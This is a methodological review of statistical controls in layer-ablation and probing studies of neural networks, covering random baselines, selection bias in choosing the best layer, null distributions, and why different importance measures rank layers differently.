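| Model | Concepts (of 17) where the handoff layer did better | Median effect relative to random windows |
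|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 2.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17 | 1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.00 |

GPT-2's figures are not informative, because ablating at the handoff layer increased the separation between the groups for most concepts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the handoff layer outperformed the rival layer for 9 of 17 concepts but outperformed random windows for only 6, so outperforming one chosen alternative is little evidence about how the handoff layer compares with the rest of the stack.

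Even in the successful models, the handoff layer usually did better than typical windows but still fell within the range of their results. No model had a p-value below 0.05 for more than 8 of its 17 concepts. The number of draws also overstates the evidence for small models. Henry drew 50 windows for Pythia-70M, which has six layers and so at most six different windows of any given width.

Depth may also explain the 76.5%. This score favours late ablations, and the main handoff layer for a concept is on average 78% of the way through the stack, while random windows are spread over all depths.

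A contiguous band cannot have perfectly depth-matched controls, because the only block at exactly its depth is the band itself. A workable substitute is to plot damage against start position and check whether the damage from ablating the chosen band lies above the trend for the nearest non-overlapping blocks.

The spread of a baseline can change with depth too. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffled its data to find how large an effect chance alone could produce at each layer. The range of these chance effects widened with depth in standard models but narrowed in GPT-OSS, which has a different design. A threshold set at layer 5 may therefore be too strict or too lenient at layer 25.

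### Same layers or any layers

Attention heads can be matched exactly by depth because every layer contains many of them. Kadir and Sonntag studied heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Earlier researchers had identified "visual" heads by measuring how much of each head's attention went to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag varied the details of this measurement to get twelve sets of 100 heads. They built layer-matched controls, which take as many other heads from each layer as the visual set does, and any-layer controls, which ignore depth.

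Masking, a removal test, stops a set's heads from attending to the image and measures how much less probable the correct answer becomes. Steering forces the heads to attend to one part of the image and tests whether the answer changes to match that part.

In the masking test, the two strongest sets lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.116 and 0.126 more on relevant images than on irrelevant ones. Both differences were larger than those for all 250 of their layer-matched controls, which averaged about zero. The choice of layers alone cannot explain this result, because the controls used the same layers.

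With steering, by contrast, none of the twelve sets clearly beat its layer-matched controls, and the lowest p-value was 0.14. The set with the strongest masking effect scored 0.148 when steered, while its controls averaged 0.147.

Random sets also varied widely under steering, with scores from −0.34 to 0.84 for individual layer-matched draws and from −0.36 to 0.77 for any-layer draws. Matching the layers did not narrow the range, so most of the variation came from which heads were drawn. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used a single random set as their control. With a range this wide, the same visual heads can look much better than the control or no better, depending on which random set is drawn.

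Comparing the two kinds of control is useful for testing a claim about depth. If a set of heads beats any-layer controls but only ties with layer-matched ones, the result is evidence that the layers matter rather than those particular heads.

### How large is the disturbance?

Layers differ in how much they write to the residual stream, so bypassing one block can disturb the stream more than bypassing another of the same width. The model may also be more sensitive to disturbances at some depths than at others. A band may stand out for either reason even if the information it writes matters little.

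Kousar and Zia separated content from size and position in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba and attention. They ablated the mixer, the part of a block that moves information between image regions, by replacing its output x with its average x̄. This adds the vector

Δ = x̄ − x

to the stream. For the control they added the same numbers in a shuffled order. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the mixer computed. If it does as much damage as Δ, the damage came from the size and position of the disturbance.

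They used ten shuffles per block and all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and tested two attention-only classifiers for comparison.

| Model | Mean accuracy lost per block (points) | Blocks where real and shuffled damage differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 |

The most damaging single ablation in MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, so an ordinary sweep would rank that block as the most important. The shuffled vectors lowered accuracy by 1.29 points at the same block. Position clearly mattered, since two disturbances of about the same size relative to the residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another.

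MambaVision's blocks may still compute something useful. Kousar and Zia divided the effect of content by the total damage, so a score of 0 means that shuffled vectors reproduce all the damage. MambaVision-T scored 0.20, Swin-T 0.24 and DeiT-Small 0.91. The main difference between MambaVision-T and Swin-T is that removing any one mixer does very little damage to MambaVision-T.

Shuffling can also be too harsh, since it may put large values where the stream normally has small ones. At the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled vectors caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. As a check, Kousar and Zia flipped the signs of randomly chosen entries, which keeps every magnitude in place, and got much the same results for MambaVision-T. One shuffle was also too few for a reliable estimate. In Swin-T's first block, the estimated effect of content was 1.65 points with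 one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

The random-block baseline applies the real ablation at other depths, while the shuffled-vector baseline keeps the band's depth but scrambles the content. If ablating a band has a larger effect than both baselines, the effect is unusually large for the band's width and depends on what the band writes.

When an experiment adds a signal instead of removing one, the researcher can make the signal the same size at every layer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) nudged a model's faulty internal state towards the correct one at six layers, with a vector of the same length at each. The average improvement was 0.023 at layer 40, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. The gap between the faulty and the correct state was always smallest at layer 40, so closing half the gap at every layer would have given the later layers a larger push. The slight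 drop after layer 54 is also evidence that the benefit does not come merely from acting later.

Removing the same number of random directions does not ensure a disturbance of the same size. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed four directions from the residual stream while training a model on bad advice. Harmful answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing four random directions left them at 27.5%. The stream has 5,120 dimensions, so four random directions would on average capture less than a thousandth of a typical vector's squared length. The chosen directions came from differences in the model's own activations and probably captured much more. Nadaf notes that the control did not match this share, so part of the difference in results could reflect how much each ablation removed.

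### Refit the probe at every position

A probe is a simple classifier, or sometimes just a direction, that reads a property from a model's activations. If a test uses a probe, the researcher should refit it for every random block, because a concept's direction can change between layers. In Henry's measurements, the cosine between a concept's direction at the start and end of a turning stretch averaged only 0.285, where 1 would mean no change. By comparison, two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer agreed at about 0.97 in most models. A direction from the chosen layer would therefore do badly at other layers even if they represented the concept equally well.

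Refitting the probe at each position means the comparison reflects both the position and how well the probe works there. Even with refitting, removing one direction does not test whether the information is necessary, because the model may hold the same information in other directions. Henry reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a probe separated the two groups of sentences with an AUC of about 0.95 both before and after the ablation. In GPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.64. The Gemma ablation removed almost nothing that a probe could read, so its effect is weak evidence about where the concept is.

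Probe accuracy is also a poor predictor of where an ablation will have the most effect. In Pythia-410M, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that accuracy was highest at layer 22, at 98.8%, but that removing the probe's direction had the largest effect at layer 9.

### Comparing single layers with random blocks

Researchers sometimes plot the best and worst single layers next to a distribution of random blocks. The best layer is the one with the highest score, which measures damage in a removal test and surviving performance in a retention test.

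Comparing a single layer with random five-layer blocks is uneven because the blocks contain more layers. A single layer that scores below the random blocks may still be important, so it also needs comparing with other single layers, just as a band needs comparing with other bands of the same width.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer far above the blocks | One layer outweighs several ordinary ones | Whether it is the first or last layer, and whether blocks that contain it also score high |
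| Best layer about equal to the blocks | One layer has the effect of several, or the score has hit a limit | Whether scores sit at the level of guessing or of the intact model |
| Worst layer nearly as good as the best | Layers are interchangeable for this score | Whether the gap exceeds the variation between repeated runs |
| Every single layer weak, blocks strong | Layers cover for one another, or damage compounds | Whether equally large disturbances compound as much |

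If one layer dominates a removal test, removing any block that contains it should do a lot of damage, and removing any other block should do little. In a 32-layer stack, an interior layer such as layer 16 belongs to five of the 28 blocks of width five. If removing those five blocks does much less damage than removing the layer alone, the single-layer result may have come from an unfamiliar input that removing the layer's neighbours as well happens to avoid.

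*Single-Pass, Depth-Selective Reading for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis* gives an example of the third pattern, using a classifier that reads the last six layers of a language model to judge opinions in reviews. On French text, the classifier scored 82.55 with access to the best single layer, 81.42 with the worst, and an average of 81.79 with random two-layer blocks. The paper treats such gaps as evidence that some layers are stronger sources than others. But three training runs of the same classifier scored between 79.51 and 82.18, so scores varied more between training runs than between layer choices.

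When layers can compensate for each other, it is common for ablating a block to do much more damage than ablating any of its layers alone. Kousar and Zia ablated the six attention mixers in MambaVision-T one at a time, and no single loss exceeded 1.13 points. The six losses add up to about 3 points, but ablating all six mixers together caused a loss of 20.6. Any set of disturbances that push the residual stream in similar directions would produce some of this growth. To measure that part, Kousar and Zia shuffled the vectors in the same way at neighbouring blocks, which preserves their alignment, and the loss was 7.8 points. The remaining 12.8 points depended on what the mixers had computed.

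Aligned shuffles reproduced most of the extra damage for pairs of neighbouring mixers, and only one of the four strongest pairs did significantly more damage than its control. Two layers that do more damage together than separately are therefore not necessarily working together.

The pattern can also be partial. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined how a model uses a name as a shortcut to an answer by blocking the attention that carried the name's information, one layer at a time. Blocking it at layer 16 had the largest effect, lowering the rate of shortcuts by 41.2 percentage points. Blocking a window of four layers had a larger effect than blocking any single layer, which the paper interprets as a sign that several layers read the name redundantly. That seems reasonable, but 41 points is not a weak effect, and layer 16 may account for much of the window's effect. Blocking only the other three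 layers would show how much they contribute.

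## Reading the best and worst single layer

The best and worst layers in a sweep rank where they do partly by chance, as does the winning block in a search. Both layers' scores therefore tend to be closer to the average in repeat measurements.

### How far apart chance puts them

Suppose all 32 layers of a model are equally important, and each measured score is the same true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. On average, the highest score will be 2.07s above the true value and the lowest 2.07s below it, so the best and worst layers will differ by about 4.1s because of measurement error alone.

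On a test of 200 questions that each ablated model answers with 50% accuracy,

s = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The best layer will score about 57% and the worst about 43%, a gap of about 15 points. It takes four times as many questions to halve that gap.

The number of layers matters less, since the expected maximum rises only from 1.63s above the mean for 12 layers to 2.43s for 80. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a bound that does not require independent errors. If M scores have a chance level μ and errors of scale σ, their expected maximum is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. The paper examines similarity between the layers of two models, where researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and deeper models have more, so deeper models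 can seem more alike just because the search is larger. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M.

In an ablation sweep, every ablated model answers the same questions, and this shrinks the gap. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all 32 scores together and leaves the differences between them alone. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two layers, the expected gap is

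4.1s × √(1 − ρ).

At 50% accuracy, ρ equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two ablated models gets right. If d is 10%, ρ is 0.8 and the gap falls from 15 points to about 6.5.

Errors can also differ in size from layer to layer, and the layers with the noisiest scores will most often rank best or worst. These errors make it hard to rank layers whose scores are close together, but they don't undermine the finding that the first layer is indispensable, since removing it does far more damage than chance could produce.

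### Choosing the layer on one split and scoring it on another

The simplest remedy is to split the questions into two sets, choose the layer using one, and report its score on the other, because luck on the first set does not carry over to the second.

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much this changes the results. EEG is a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They took six neural networks built for such recordings and fitted a probe at each internal stage. Then they compared the highest test score with the test score of the stage that had done best on separate validation data:

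inflation = highest test score of any stage − test score of the validation-selected stage.

Across 36 cases, covering six models and three datasets with either pretrained or random weights, the inflation averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. In nine cases, the intermediate stage chosen on test data looked better than the model's output stage, while the one chosen on validation data was worse than the output by more than 0.01. For the LuMamba model on an Alzheimer's dataset, the stage chosen on test data beat the output by 0.006, while the stage chosen on validation data was 0.139 worse than the output.

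Averaging their results by dataset shows that most of the inflation came from the smallest test set.

| Dataset | Five-second recordings in the test set | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159 | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement) | 1,152 | 0.016 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 2,600 | 0.011 |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of luck on the test data. The difference also widens when a small validation set picks a stage whose test score is below what the best stage would really achieve.

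An intermediate peak remained after validation selection in 11 of the 36 cases. The largest, a lead of 0.202 over the output, was in a model that Jeon and colleagues had built. The same network with random weights had a lead of 0.183, so nearly all of the peak came from the network's design. A researcher therefore needs a comparison with random weights, as well as a validation split, to credit training with a layer's high score.

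The bias has been much smaller in several probe studies of language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested twelve layers per model, divided the data into three parts, and scored each part with the layer that had done best on the other two. The highest score exceeded the resulting score by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found a bias of at most 0.010. Several layers in such studies can score almost the same. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best candidate layers of each model differed by less than 0.015. Choosing the wrong layer then barely lowers the score, so a small bias does not mean that the search has found a special layer.

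Splitting the data doesn't have to reduce the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 layers using five-fold cross-validation on the training data and kept the evaluation data for the final score.

A later check on new data can also justify an informal choice of layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) gave a 64-layer Qwen model passages in various languages, with a table that assigned a letter to each language, and asked for the passage's letter. The paper then replaced the residual stream near the end of the prompt with the stream from a passage in another language. If the transplanted stream carries the language, the model should answer with the letter that the table in its own prompt assigns to the other language.

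Mazaheri had picked layer 39 after a preliminary screen. On the 25 passages used for selection, the model gave the predicted letter 40.0 percentage points more often than the other wrong letters. The difference was 36.4 points on 55 other passages, so the effect at layer 39 was real. Mazaheri points out that this does not show layer 39 was the right choice, because another screen might have picked a different layer with an equally real effect.

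### Comparing the best layer with the best of many null sweeps

A second remedy uses all the data for the sweep and estimates how high the best score would be if the layers did not differ. The researcher shuffles the data to create a null sweep, records its highest score, repeats this thousands of times, and compares the real maximum with these null maxima. Comparing it with the scores of all the null layers would overstate its significance, because the real score was selected for being the highest.

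For an ablation sweep, the shuffle can work question by question. Each question has 32 results, one per ablated layer, and the shuffle deals them out to the layers at random. A hard question stays hard in every null sweep, so the procedure accounts for the shared test items. With only two layers, this means randomly swapping their results. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used such swaps within each participant to compare how well two layers predicted brain activity. (Dealing results out at random also breaks up the similarity between neighbouring layers, so borderline p-values need some caution.)

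Similarity scores between two models need a different shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reorders the inputs of one model, using the same new order for all its layers, and takes the maximum score over all pairs of layers, one from each model. The shuffle breaks the link between the two models but keeps the relations among the layers within each.

The correction matters most when there are many candidates. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B for those where the model's internal arrangement of demographic groups matches real differences in their survey answers, as measured by rank correlation. For groups defined by age and party, the best head reached 0.74. In shuffled data, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the six kinds of group, so 0.74 is clearly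 more than luck. But choosing the head on one part of the data and scoring it on another lowered the correlation to between 0.59 and 0.63. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

A report on the best layer needs both the null maxima, to test whether that layer beats chance, and the split, to estimate its score more fairly.

Test items that share a source have to stay together in the shuffle. Robbani also ran a causal sweep over all 32 layers, with 240 test items for each kind of group. The 240 items came from only 12 pairs of groups, with 20 questions per pair, so he shuffled whole pairs. Treating the items as independent would have made the evidence seem much stronger than it was.

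### A sweep in which the layers do differ

Layer differences can easily pass a test of this kind. *DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) studied the memory that a model keeps while it processes a long text. At every layer, the model stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, for attention to use later. Pruning saves memory by discarding the vectors of tokens that receive little attention.

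They pruned one layer at a time in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had the models summarize documents from four datasets of 1,000 documents each. They measured summary quality by ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary. Their test statistic was the variance of the layers' average scores, which they compared with the variance after randomly reassigning layer labels 10,000 times.

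In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, no shuffled variance was as large as the real one. That gives p ≈ 0.0001, the smallest value that 10,000 shuffles can produce. The real variance was 10.86 to 163.38 standard deviations above the shuffled average. These figures measure how strong the evidence is that layers differ, and with 1,000 documents even modest differences could produce evidence this strong.

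The variance test covers the whole profile, so it does not establish which layer is the most sensitive. The most sensitive layer also changed with the model and the dataset. Pruning that lowered ROUGE-1 more also tended to make the summaries shorter, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.99 on the two datasets where Dehghanighobadi and Fischer report the relationship. Some of the lost quality may therefore come from summaries that stop too early.

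The differences between layers were still useful for pruning. With total memory fixed, pruning each layer according to its predicted sensitivity raised the Gemma model's ROUGE-1 on scientific papers from 26.75 to 29.75. Protecting the two middle layers instead raised it to 28.47, but the same rule lowered ROUGE-1 on government reports from 26.76 to 23.24.

### Ties for first place

Some sweeps have no single best layer. *Refit the Probe* trained small models to track how deeply brackets are nested and fitted a probe for the nesting depth at each layer. Every type of model reached exactly 100% probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer was whichever of these the software returned.

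The choice of best layer mattered for the next step, in which the researcher removed the probe's direction at that layer and measured the loss in accuracy. In four-layer Mamba models, the best layer was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Removing the direction at layer 2 reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14%, while removing it at layer 3 did not reduce it. Averaging the runs would have made the model look unstable, although the variation came from how the software broke ties. The paper's solution is to take the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within half a point of the maximum.

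When results vary widely between runs, the choice of peak layer can be almost as arbitrary as in a tie. In the Pythia-410M sweep mentioned earlier, damage peaked at layer 9 with an average of 21.2 points, but the standard deviation across the four training runs was 23.0 points. Four new runs could easily put the peak at a different layer.

A bootstrap gives a rough estimate of how stable a layer's rank is. From a test of 200 questions, the researcher draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, then recomputes the whole sweep and records the order of the layers. After a thousand draws, each layer has a range of ranks and a share of first places. Robbani did something similar with random halves of his data. For groups defined by religion and party, the same attention head came first in 87 of 200 splits, a high share for one of 1,024 candidates. For groups defined by race and religion, the choice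 of head was close to random. Such shares overstate the winner's stability, because every resample comes from the data in which it won.

If several layers keep changing places, the researcher should report the whole profile with its uncertainty and leave the peak unnamed. Mazaheri repeated his transplants with three different pairings of passages:

| Layer | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 | Pairing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
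| 36 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| 39 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 42 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| 45 | 22.7 | 33.0 | 33.7 |

*How much more often the model gave the predicted letter than other wrong letters, in percentage points.*

The best single layer depends on the pairing. Layer 39 leads in one pairing, layer 45 leads in another, and layers 39 and 42 tie in the third. In all three, the effect was absent at the tested layers from 24 to 33, appeared at layer 36, and levelled off from layer 39 to layer 45.

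### Best, worst and random layers in BLADE

*BLADE* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the best and worst single layers with several sets of four layers. BLADE is a program that stops a reasoning model once it has written enough to answer correctly. A probe reads the model's activations at certain points in the text and estimates whether it has written enough.

The score is the share of tokens saved, plus three times any relative gain in accuracy or minus five times any relative loss. The unmodified model scores 0. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks for two 36-layer models.

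| Layers the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single layer | −0.162 | 0.024 |
| Last layer | −0.006 | 0.054 |
| Best single layer | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Four random layers (average of ten sets) | 0.166 | 0.151 |
| Four adjacent middle layers | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Four evenly spaced layers | 0.151 | 0.176 |
| Four layers selected by BLADE | 0.213 | 0.175 |
| All layers | 0.103 | 0.147 |

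The best single layer was the one that scored highest on validation data, so luck on the benchmarks should not inflate its score. It still scored lower than the average of four random layers in both models. A probe that reads four layers has four times as much input, so this result is evidence that reading several layers helps, but it doesn't show that any one layer is unimportant.

Fu and colleagues treat the gap between the best and worst single layers as a sign that performance depends on the choice of layer. In Qwen3-8B the gap is 0.262, larger than any difference between methods in the table that doesn't involve the worst layer. In Qwen3-4B it is only 0.051. They don't report how much the results for either layer vary between repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the smaller gap is noise.

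The four layers that BLADE selected are fairly compared with four random layers. The selected layers scored 0.047 higher than the average of ten random sets in the larger model and 0.024 higher in the smaller one, where two simple rules did as well as BLADE. The paper gives only the average for the random sets, so some of them may have matched the selected layers. Even if the selected layers beat all ten sets, the rank p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

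The clearest reason not to read much into the chosen layers is that they varied when Fu and colleagues repeated the selection ten times. They measured the agreement between two runs by dividing the number of layers both sets shared by the number that appeared in either. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.119, compared with about 0.07 for sets drawn at random from 36 layers. Two sets of four that share one layer score 0.143, so a typical pair of runs had at most one layer in common. The rankings of all the layers were also uncorrelated between runs. Yet the probe performed almost identically each time, with an average AUC of 0.871 and a standard deviation of 0.004.

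Many different sets of layers evidently carry the information the probe needs, so Fu and colleagues warn against treating the selected layers as the only critical set.

### The smallest possible p-value for a block

More questions reduce the noise in a sweep, and more shuffles allow smaller p-values, but neither adds positions for a block. A 32-layer model has 32 − 8 + 1 = 25 positions for a block of eight layers. If ablating the chosen band does more damage than ablating any of the other 24 blocks, its rank p-value is 1/25 = 0.04, the lowest possible value. Excluding the two blocks that contain the first or last layer leaves 23 positions and raises the minimum to 0.043.

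The 25 positions also provide less information than 25 independent ones would, because blocks that start one layer apart share seven of their eight layers. At most four positions can be chosen without overlap (layers 1–8, 9–16, 17–24 and 25–32). With only those four, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25.

A rank p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the band without looking at these scores. Picking the top block after seeing them would give p = 0.04 in every sweep.

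When the number of possible choices is small, a researcher can test them all. An earlier version of *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) argued that a diagnostic could identify which parts of a network to repair by further training. The method picked three of the network's seven groups of layers, which allowed only 35 possible selections. The paper tested all 35 and withdrew the claim. The diagnostic's selection corrected a net seven or eight errors. But the 15 selections that included its top-ranked group corrected a net 6.2 on average, while the 20 without that group introduced a net 1.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from that one group, regardless of which two were selected with it.

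### What more models and tasks add

Testing more models compensates for the limited number of block positions. Suppose a rule fixed in advance picks one band in each of five 32-layer models, and these bands rank 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 5th and 8th among their 25 positions. None is significant alone, since the lowest p-value is 2/25 = 0.08. But the ranks add up to 22, and if position made no difference, so that each rank was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 25, the probability of a total that low or lower would be only 0.003.

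That calculation assumes the models are independent. Five sizes of one model family, trained on the same text, may all be fragile at the same relative depth. The small p-value could then reflect depth alone, so the blocks still need to come from a similar depth, as described for random-block baselines. Results from different developers' models are stronger evidence.

Further tasks on the same model add less to a block test. The 25 blocks are the same each time, and a block whose ablation harms the model in general will rank high on every task, so the p-values from five tasks cannot be combined as if they came from five models. Extra tasks are more useful for checking whether a single layer ranked first by luck. If it did, it has a 1-in-32 chance of ranking first again in another sweep of the 32 layers with different questions. Ranking first twice is therefore good evidence that the layer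 matters, although a layer that ranks first on two different tasks is unlikely to be specialised in either.

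## How layer rankings change with the measure and the data

A layer ranking can replicate on new questions and still change completely when a researcher measures importance differently. Published rankings use several quantities that are all called "importance" but describe different properties of a layer.

### Four quantities called importance

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Removal loss | How much the loss rises when the researcher bypasses the layer |
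| Gradient size | How steeply the loss changes as the layer's weights start to move |
| Input–output similarity | How closely the residual stream after the layer points in the same direction as before it |
| Update size | How far fine-tuning moves the layer's weights |

A layer can have a low input-output similarity but a removal loss near zero if it turns the residual stream sharply in a direction that no later layer uses. Unlike the other three measures, update size can be measured only after someone trains the model on a new task.

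Some of these measures do agree. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity between each layer's input and output with the average squared gradient of its weights, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On maths and on code, the rank correlation between the two measures was between −0.76 and −0.91. The layers that most change the direction of the residual stream therefore tend to have the largest gradients, and a researcher can find them with little computation because measuring similarity doesn't require gradients. But both measures describe the model before fine-tuning, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts how much fine-tuning will change a layer's weights.

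### Necessity and plasticity

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared removal loss, which they call necessity, with update size, which they call plasticity, in 17 models. They measure necessity by bypassing one layer at a time. They measure plasticity by fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction ΔW to each chosen weight matrix. A layer's plasticity is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of its correction.

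They ranked the layers by each score and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the average over ten tasks, such as code, maths and multiple-choice questions. The Mamba models are state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention as transformers do.

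| Model | Layers | Correlation | Correlation without the first layer | First layer's share of total removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 89% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | −0.47 | −0.40 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | −0.23 | −0.16 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | +0.10 | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.69 | 32% |
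| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | −0.48 | −0.43 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.59 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | +0.05 | 61% |
| Mamba-130m | 24 | +0.22 | +0.22 | 30% |
| Mamba-370m | 48 | +0.22 | +0.20 | 29% |
| Mamba-790m | 48 | +0.25 | +0.26 | 9% |
| Mamba-2.8b | 64 | +0.28 | +0.29 | 7% |

All eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters have a negative correlation, with a mean of −0.39. Removing their early layers tends to do the most damage, while fine-tuning makes its largest changes near the output. The strength of the correlation varies widely, and Qwen3-14B's value of −0.06 is close to zero.

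In the Mamba models, fine-tuning changes the middle layers most and removing layers hurts most at the two ends, but the two regions overlap enough to make the correlation between the two measures positive. RWKV, another design without attention, has a correlation of +0.54. Falcon-Mamba-7B is an exception, at −0.02. In the two largest transformers, fine-tuning also substantially changes early layers, and the correlation is near zero. Two models are too few to show how the trend continues at larger sizes.

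The first layer's very large removal loss explains little of the negative values, because it counts as only one rank among 16 or more. Excluding that layer moves the mean for the eight smaller transformers from −0.39 to −0.35, and all eight values stay negative.

LoRA could have influenced the result by concentrating changes in certain layers, so Abbes and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of 13 models. Every correlation kept its sign, and the weakest, for Qwen3-14B, strengthened from −0.06 to −0.23.

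Another control restricted both scores to the same part of each layer. With attention only, the correlation was −0.58 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.07 in Qwen3-8B. With feed-forward networks only, it was −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.15 in Qwen3-8B. The paper treats this control as ruling out a mismatch between the parts that each score covers, but it does so only for Llama, because the opposition largely disappears in Qwen3-8B.

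Other measures tend to agree with either necessity or plasticity. In the transformers, gradient size correlated at +0.47 with necessity and −0.66 with plasticity, while the average size of a layer's activations correlated at −0.35 with necessity and +0.84 with plasticity. Researchers who select "important" layers by gradient size will therefore tend to pick different parts of the stack from those who select by activation size.

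### Why removal loss and update size diverge

Abbes and colleagues explain the divergence with a second-order approximation, which is easiest to follow for a layer with a single weight θ. Let g be the slope of the loss at the current weight and H the curvature, meaning how quickly that slope changes. If the weight moves by δ, the loss changes by about

gδ + ½Hδ².

Fine-tuning moves the weight to the lowest point of this curve, at δ = −g/H, so

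update size = |g| / H.

Removing the layer sets its weight to zero, so δ = −θ and

removal loss = −gθ + ½Hθ².

High curvature makes the update smaller and the removal loss larger. As an example, take two layers that both have θ = 2 and g = −1 but differ in curvature:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature H | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient size | 1 | 1 |
| Update size | 0.1 | 1 |
| Removal loss | 22 | 4 |

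The layers tie on gradient size, B ranks first on update size, and A ranks first on removal loss. In a real layer, θ and g are long vectors and H is a matrix, but curvature has the same two effects. If curvature is high in early layers and low in late ones, the rankings by update size and removal loss will run in opposite directions.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and setting a layer's weights to zero is a large change, so the removal formula can at best indicate the direction of the effect. The argument also doesn't explain why early layers should have higher curvature. The researchers used the average squared gradient as a proxy for curvature, and in transformers it rose with necessity and fell with plasticity. This is weak confirmation because the proxy is almost the same as gradient size, which they had already compared with both scores.

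The paper also proves that the first half of a transformer must carry at least a share

κ / (κ + L(1 + β)ᴸ)

of the total removal loss. Here κ is, up to a constant, how many times larger the first layer's update is than any later one, and β limits how strongly a layer's update responds to a small change in its input. For 32 layers and β = 0.1, κ would have to be about 675 to guarantee even half. The measured profiles are much better evidence than the theorem.

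### Scoring by likelihood or by generated answers

The scoring rule can change a layer ranking even if the model, questions and intervention stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU. Under likelihood scoring, the researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each answer option and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Under generation, the model writes a reply token by token, and a program extracts the answer.

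Under two versions of likelihood scoring, only removing the earliest layers hurt performance much. When the model was tested on generation, removing middle or deep layers also reduced performance substantially. Based on likelihood scoring alone, most of the layers would have seemed expendable.

Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and long-range coherence depend on the whole stack. Part of the difference between generation and likelihood scoring may simply arise because errors accumulate as a model writes. If removing layers gives each token a 1% chance of a serious error, a 200-token reply would be free of such errors only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Likelihood scoring avoids this accumulation because it compares a few fixed options. A damaged model might also favour the right option but write it in a form that the scoring program can't read. Counting the unreadable replies would show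 how much this matters.

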